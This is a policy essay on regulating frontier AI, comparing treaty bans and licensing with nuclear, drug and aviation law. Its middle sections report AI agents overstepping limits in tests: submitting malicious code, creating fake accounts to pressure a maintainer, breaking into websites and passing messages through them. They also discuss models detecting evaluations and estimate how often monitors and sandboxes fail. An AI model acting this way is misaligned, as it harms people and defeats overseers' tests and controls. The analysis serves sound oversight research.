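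Developers have also looked for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and assist users. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in using it as a limit, including that it doesn't reflect the later training. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, Radar Digital reports. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss alone could push companies to do more of the later training, which may carry its own risks.

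A treaty can therefore measure some quantities in AI, but none indicates danger as reliably as kilograms of plutonium. Scher and colleagues accept this and treat their proposed limits as guesses. Their proposed technical body could test new models and revise the limits, and in an emergency its director could make immediate changes that last 30 days.

### Limits on research

Lowering the limits would eventually mean inspecting very small computers. To stay equally strict, the 16-chip rule would have to shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years if gains were threefold a year, and in about a year and a half if they were sixfold. The rule would next reach ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider it wrong to monitor. They therefore restrict research too in their draft, although they concede that this is normally a bad idea.

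The restricted areas include training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose models or greatly reduce the compute they need. They also include faster AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites, where it would be harder to detect. The technical body would review some of this work and forbid the rest. Developers could still work on narrow applications, such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation.

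MIRI cites the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it is conceived. The law has proved hard to enforce against publishers. In 1979 the government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar information. A leaked AI training method does more damage than such an article, because a better method reduces the number of chips a developer needs, while a bomb-maker still has to find plutonium or enriched uranium.

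The research limits also go further than the main chemical and nuclear treaties, which allow some research on nerve agents and the nuclear fuel cycle. Scher and colleagues think verification is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so inspectors could interview them. But McCandlish expects AI to take over more of the work of improving algorithms. The draft allows existing models to keep running, and inspectors would have to distinguish a model inventing a training method from one writing ordinary software.

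AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* takes the opposite approach. Its Plan A would delay superintelligence until 2040 but make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies could catch up with the leaders. Publication removes the need to police researchers, but it also lets anyone with a hidden cluster use every efficiency gain. Plan A therefore depends more than MIRI's draft on finding all the chips, and backslashN's objection applies especially strongly to it.

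### The argument over the nuclear analogy

Critics of the comparison point out that AI is general-purpose. A centrifuge plant does little besides enrich uranium, whereas the same AI model can tutor students, write software and search a bank's systems for weaknesses. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that limits on who may build powerful AI would be hard to enforce, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. They add that such limits would leave society dependent on a few developers, and they prefer to strengthen society's defences. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, perhaps including biological ones, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

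AI also has no clearly separate peaceful use. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to no more than about 5%, and weapons typically use about 90%, so inspectors can tell when a plant has moved away from ordinary civilian work. The draft's nearest equivalent is to let people run existing models but restrict training new ones. But in reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its training producing answers, which resembles ordinary use. The distinction would also fail once somebody trained a model that was dangerous to run, because any chip able to run it would then be a danger. AI is among the hardest cases by the two tests that Vaynman and Volpe applied to military technologies: its civilian and military uses look alike, and it is spreading through both the economy and the armed forces.

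Supporters of the analogy can reply that the nuclear lines were also matters of judgement. In 1946 an American panel led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. It hoped that scientists could treat uranium and plutonium to make them unusable in bombs, but this was far too optimistic. The 20% line between low and high enrichment is a convention, and critics still dispute the size of the significant quantity. The NPT promised its members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which engineers hoped to use for digging canals, and India described its first nuclear test, in 1974, as a peaceful explosion. Governments nevertheless built a working inspection system around such lines.

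This is a good answer to anyone who demands a natural boundary before agreeing to a treaty, but it does not address copying or the speed of change. Nuclear negotiators argued over where to draw a line on a fixed scale, so they could leave a poor compromise in place for decades. A compute limit that is right when governments sign could be far too loose by the first review conference, which the draft treaty schedules after three years.

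### What governments would give up

Most governments could give up chemical weapons with little loss because they had better weapons. AI is more valuable to them than chemical weapons were. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft agreement would sacrifice useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and surrender the American lead in AI. The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which limits the loss to what future models would have added.

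The value of superintelligence depends on whether its builder could control it. In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a government that believed superintelligence would destroy its makers would have nothing to gain from cheating, so even weak inspections would be enough to keep it compliant. A government that trusted its engineers to control superintelligence might expect to dominate the world, and only a very high chance of detection would deter it.

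Better safety research could weaken a ban on superintelligence. As scientists learned to control more capable systems, governments would have less reason to fear superintelligence and more to gain from building it first, so they would be most tempted to cheat when the ban was almost ready to be lifted.

### How the ban could end

Proposals to ban superintelligence usually include conditions under which the ban would end, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has none. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025, with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories. The statement calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It does not specify who would judge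 whether scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make models act as their developers intend, would need a multi-year record of success and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Political leaders might also require progress on unemployment or the concentration of power. Both the United States and China would have to agree to any fundamental changes to the agreement, so either could keep the ban in force.

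Both proposals are prohibitions, because no company could get an exemption by proving that its own model was safe. Lifting the ban would still require evidence, some of which the ban would prevent researchers from collecting. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Years of success with weaker models would be uncertain evidence about such systems, and building one to test it would be illegal.

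## Frontier AI: what carries over from drug and reactor approval

Without banning frontier AI, a government could require developers to win approval for each model before releasing it, as drug makers must for new medicines. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a regime, lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the idea's supporters. In the same year, Carpenter and Ezell doubted that AI yet met the conditions that make the FDA's veto work, though they thought new policies or changes in the industry might create those conditions.

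### The conditions two years on

The leading companies are easier to identify and question than they were in 2024. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a safety accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each has since agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Carpenter and Ezell think such teams matter because a compliance department produces the records that let a regulator see what a firm is doing. Businesses that modify a model and build it into their own products are harder to monitor, and they often lack both the staff to test it and the developer's inside knowledge.

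Testing has also become more visible. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, has studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report certain incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that under this approach, companies choose how to manage risks and disclose their evidence, and government bodies check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have similar laws. The White House commitments, however, are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. Carpenter and Ezell's benchmark is banking, where American agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022.

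Researchers measuring AI risk now have real incidents to study, but they still cannot say how often a catastrophe would occur. Much testing takes the form of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. They can easily miss a harm that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that regulators applied to American mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

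The regulated product is hardly better defined than before. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold most of Anthropic's 2026 models did not reach. Control of unapproved activity is also weak. Carpenter and Ezell expected the firms that rent out computing power to notice large training runs, but a company that owns its chips can train a model and use it internally without any customer seeing it. *Certified Safe* puts such unsanctioned use first among the challenges to its design.

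American drug law also began without a veto. Carpenter and Ezell point out that under a 1906 act, officials could inspect medicines and remove them only after they were on sale. SB 53 resembles that early stage. The drug regime took most of a century to develop, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that the same gradual approach could fail with AI if an early disaster were irreversible.

### Harm before release

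Unlike a failed drug left on the shelf, an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, and a thief who copies it can use it without finishing the tests.

In a July 2026 hacking exercise, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

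Other companies had similar trouble. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that in May they broke into a German website and used it to leave each other messages. Agents breached government websites during testing, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

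A regulator who examined models only at release would not have prevented harm of this kind. In AISI's case the attack happened during the test itself, much as the TGN1412 trial injured its own volunteers. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more opportunities for such harm unless it also sets rules for the test environment. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies asked that models be examined before companies deploy them internally as well as externally (ARI 2026).

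### Models that recognise a test

A pill works the same way in a trial as it does at home, but an AI model may suspect that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, good test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

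Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in one ordinary task in 20, but never when it recognises a test. If it never recognises a test, an examiner needs 59 tests for a 95% chance of catching it. If it recognises a random 96% of tests, it misbehaves in only one test in 500, and the examiner needs about 1,500 for the same chance. If it always recognises one kind of test, more tests of that kind will not help.

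The 96% figure probably overstates the problem, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic made a narrower measurement using tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

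A model can also behave worse when it thinks a situation is unreal. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran AISI's exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way when its targets were real, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such attacks as important evidence against a model, even if the model believed nobody would be hurt.

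Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests, and on the road some of them released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, and the EU later made road tests compulsory. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did, but an AI model may learn to detect tests and behave differently in them without its developer knowing. As with road tests, developers can monitor models in real use, typically by having one frontier model review another's actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. AISI warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

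### Models that change within weeks

An approved drug stays the same molecule for decades, so doctors' reports about it accumulate. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 in July 2026, and by mid-November Anthropic had followed it with Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. A standard ten-month drug review that began in July would still have been under way.

A model's behaviour can also change without a new version number. Developers and their customers can retrain it on new examples, or connect it to software that gives it tools and memory. Evidence about the original model is still somewhat relevant, but there is no accepted way to judge how much. Carpenter and Ezell add that this makes incident reports harder to combine, since two reports about the same model may concern systems that behave differently.

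Medical-device law offers a partial solution. In 2022 Congress confirmed that the FDA could approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then update its software without a new application, provided it stays within the plan. A similar permit for AI could specify which tests each update must pass. This would suit routine adjustments, but not an update that produced an unforeseen ability.

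### Features that transfer

Drug regulators let more people take a drug as evidence accumulates, and AI companies can release models the same way. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a new model 20 tasks a day for 30 days, and none of the 600,000 tasks goes seriously wrong. By the rule of three, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 200,000. If customers then set the model a billion tasks a day, that rate would mean 5,000 failures a day. Releasing it to 1% of customers first would reduce that to 50. After a week without a failure, the highest plausible rate would fall to about one in 23 million.

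The calculation assumes that somebody would notice a failure, that employees' tasks resemble customers' tasks, and that each failure does limited harm. A staged release gives little protection if a single failure could be catastrophic, or if the model can copy itself to a computer outside the company's control.

Developers can also pay for tests without controlling them, as drug companies do. An AI regulator would need the same authority the FDA has over test methods and raw results, which a deadline for hiring an auditor does not provide.

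Incident reporting carries over well if it starts before release. Companies must report serious and unexpected reactions in a drug trial to the FDA within 15 days, or within seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. SB 53 also allows 15 days, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under that law, though, a loss of control generally must be reported only if it causes death or injury, or if the model deceives its developer in a way that greatly increases the danger, so a break-in at a website might not qualify. Irwin, citing Reuters, notes that OpenAI officials knew about the German incident for weeks before it became public.

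Near misses are worth reporting too, because they can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. In October the White House's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It assigned one of its vice-chairs, Emil Michael, to set up the reporting system, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

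Withdrawal can be much faster for AI than for drugs. The FDA took four years to remove Makena after its failed trial, whereas *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. A bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (Roll Call, 2026). *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California's proposals of November 2026 also include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies. None of these powers can recall model weights that people have already downloaded.

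### A licence with several gates

*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval throughout a model's development. Any model that a company plans to train using more than a set, large amount of computing power would have to pass through the stages below.

| Stage | What the developer supplies | What the regulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Model details, a timetable, a forecast of capabilities, and proof of agreed safety and security measures | Grants or refuses authorisation to train |
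| During training | A plan with experiments to meet each requirement | Monitors training and sets the requirements for release |
| After training | Results of the experiments | Verifies the results and checks them against each requirement |
| Release and use | Continuing safety and security measures | Issues a "deployment card" that sets the legal conditions of use |

Requiring approval before training addresses theft and accidents during development, which a release licence would not. The capability forecast is useful even if it proves wrong. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating a model's capabilities at checkpoints during training, and if those estimates exceeded the forecast, the regulator would know while there was still time to stop.

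The design follows how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. *Certified Safe* calls that process remarkably successful, citing only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. The figure leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. During development, Boeing had made a flight-control program more powerful, and the FAA officials who assessed the aircraft did not fully understand the change. The agency had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator could easily face both problems, and it would have fewer experts and a faster-changing product to assess.

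Writing the list of requirements would be harder still. Aircraft engineers know that an airliner must survive an engine failure on take-off, and they know how to test for it. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that regulators do not yet have a complete list of requirements for AI, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. For example, regulators could easily write a requirement that a model never deceive its operators, but a model that recognises the experiment might behave honestly only to pass it.

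### Safety cases without component records

OpenAI introduced safety cases in November 2026 and now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The proof is an argument, as in reactor licensing, rather than a trial, as in drug approval.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) divides arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, or that it is trustworthy even though it could do great harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops holding as models improve. After the break-ins of 2026, few leading developers could make this argument about hacking.

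The argument from controls comes closest to reactor analysis, because engineers can measure how often a safeguard fails. Suppose a model attempts something forbidden in one task in 10,000, a monitor misses 2% of the attempts, and a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) fails to contain 1% of those the monitor misses. If the failures are independent, one task in 50 million ends in an escape, which is 20 escapes a day at a billion tasks a day. If whatever gets past the monitor also gets past the sandbox a tenth of the time, the rate rises to one in five million, or 200 escapes a day.

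Safeguards may fail together more often in AI than in reactors. If a monitor and the model it watches were trained on similar data with similar methods, they may have the same blind spots. A capable model, unlike a flood that threatens a reactor's backup generators, might also look for the weakest safeguard and act only when it expects to succeed. That safeguard's record against earlier models would then be a poor guide to its next failure.

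Reactor engineers use data from thousands of reactor-years of operation to estimate how often pumps and valves fail. The nearest equivalents for AI are incident reports and test results, but each new model makes part of that record obsolete. AISI's 9 bad runs out of 43 came from one task with unusual permissions, so an analyst could not use them as a general rate of misbehaviour in an event tree.

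Researchers can partly make up for the shortage by building models with known faults, as engineers in Idaho drained the coolant from a reactor built for that test. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could use the model only as a customer would, and failed. The result supports giving auditors more access than customers have. But one planted fault is far too few to estimate how often auditors miss faults, and accidental faults may be harder to find.

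### The burden of proof in American bills

Three major bills to regulate frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These bills and several other proposals differ over who has to prove what.

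| Proposal | Who must make the case | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developer, to win approval before release | The model stays unreleased |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developer, to meet government standards; Commerce Secretary, to block a model as unacceptably dangerous | The outcome depends on how officials write the standards |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Government, to block a model | The developer can release the model |
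| Anthropic's draft | Commerce Department, in federal court | The developer can release the model |
| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Government, in an emergency | The model keeps running |

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill takes the prohibition approach. It would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the AI industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

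The MONITOR Act and Anthropic's draft are furthest apart. Politico published the draft in October, after Anthropic had circulated it in Congress. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and make a detailed case that the model posed a risk. According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or outside evaluators. It would also have had to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

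If nobody can put a probability on catastrophe, neither the developer nor the regulator can easily prove its case. Under the MONITOR Act, that uncertainty would tend to keep a model off the market, depending on how much proof the regulator demanded. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could usually release the model anyway. The EPA lost its 1989 asbestos ban over gaps in its evidence, and the Commerce Department would know much less about a new model than the EPA knew about asbestos. A lawsuit could also still be under way when the developer replaced the model a few months later.

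The draft's defenders reasonably worry about political abuse, since a government could use a licence to punish a firm it dislikes. Hashim, a strong critic of the draft, describes Anthropic as a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. But an agency could refuse a licence and then defend its decision in court, which would give the developer some protection without allowing release in the meantime. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company would revise the draft's wording on overriding state laws, and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.

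None of these proposals is law. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau and colleagues. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in controlling development, because it would place government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and Anthropic released at least two successors to Mythos 5 in less than six months.

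### Bans and self-assessment in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses both forms of regulation. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. A company cannot escape these bans by showing that its system is accurate or secure. The act also forbids police to use live facial recognition in public places, but like the narcotics treaty, it allows authorized exceptions. Police may use it for purposes such as finding a missing child, normally with advance permission from a court or an independent authority.

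For "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. The assessment must show that the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. In most cases the provider does the assessment itself, and no official has to approve the result. This resembles chemical registration under REACH more than drug approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026.

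Frontier models come under a third set of rules. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it does not need permission to release it. From August 2026, the Commission can evaluate such models itself, fine developers and, if necessary, restrict or recall a model. A company that sells software for sorting job applications must complete a formal assessment before sale, while the developer of the underlying frontier model mainly faces the risk of a later order.

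### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing fear that companies would capture the regulator. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could have certified themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A regulator could reduce this competition by assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose them. The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having the government do the testing.

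Government testers would still come from a small pool of experts. One of Ziosi's co-authors now works at Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives SB 53 incident reports, and an adviser to the project has moved to OpenAI. These moves are not evidence of wrongdoing, and a regulator needs people who understand the technology, but an official who hopes to work for a company soon has a reason not to offend it.

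Licensing would also delay useful models. A ten-month review would amount to a ban on a product that its maker replaces every few months. Regulators could set short review deadlines for small updates and longer ones for large gains in capability. The rule for missed deadlines would matter as much as their length. An understaffed agency would approve dangerous models by accident if a model could go ahead whenever the agency failed to object in time, as drugs could under the 1938 act, but it would block safe models if a missed deadline counted as refusal.

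Licensing might protect large companies from competition, because they can afford lawyers and long tests more easily than small ones. A high licensing threshold would exempt most small developers, and the FDA already waives the application fee for a small company's first drug. The cost of training has so far kept most firms away from the frontier. If better methods lowered that cost, however, Carpenter and Ezell expect that the new entrants would be less able to comply. A regulator would then have to exempt some capable models or drive their developers out of the market.

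The hardest objection to answer about strict AI rules is foreign competition. Such rules could push research to countries with looser ones, and other governments might relax their rules to attract it. Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug rules abroad became stricter instead. European countries once demanded weaker evidence than the United States, but they moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider the European standard stricter. Access to a large market gives foreign companies a reason to accept its rules, and an AI regulator could use the same leverage over any developer that wants to sell there. But it could do little about a developer that released its model weights for free, and a cyberattack by a model trained abroad could reach victims at home even if the model was never sold there. For that reason, Carpenter and Ezell consider common international rules far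 more important for AI than for medicines.
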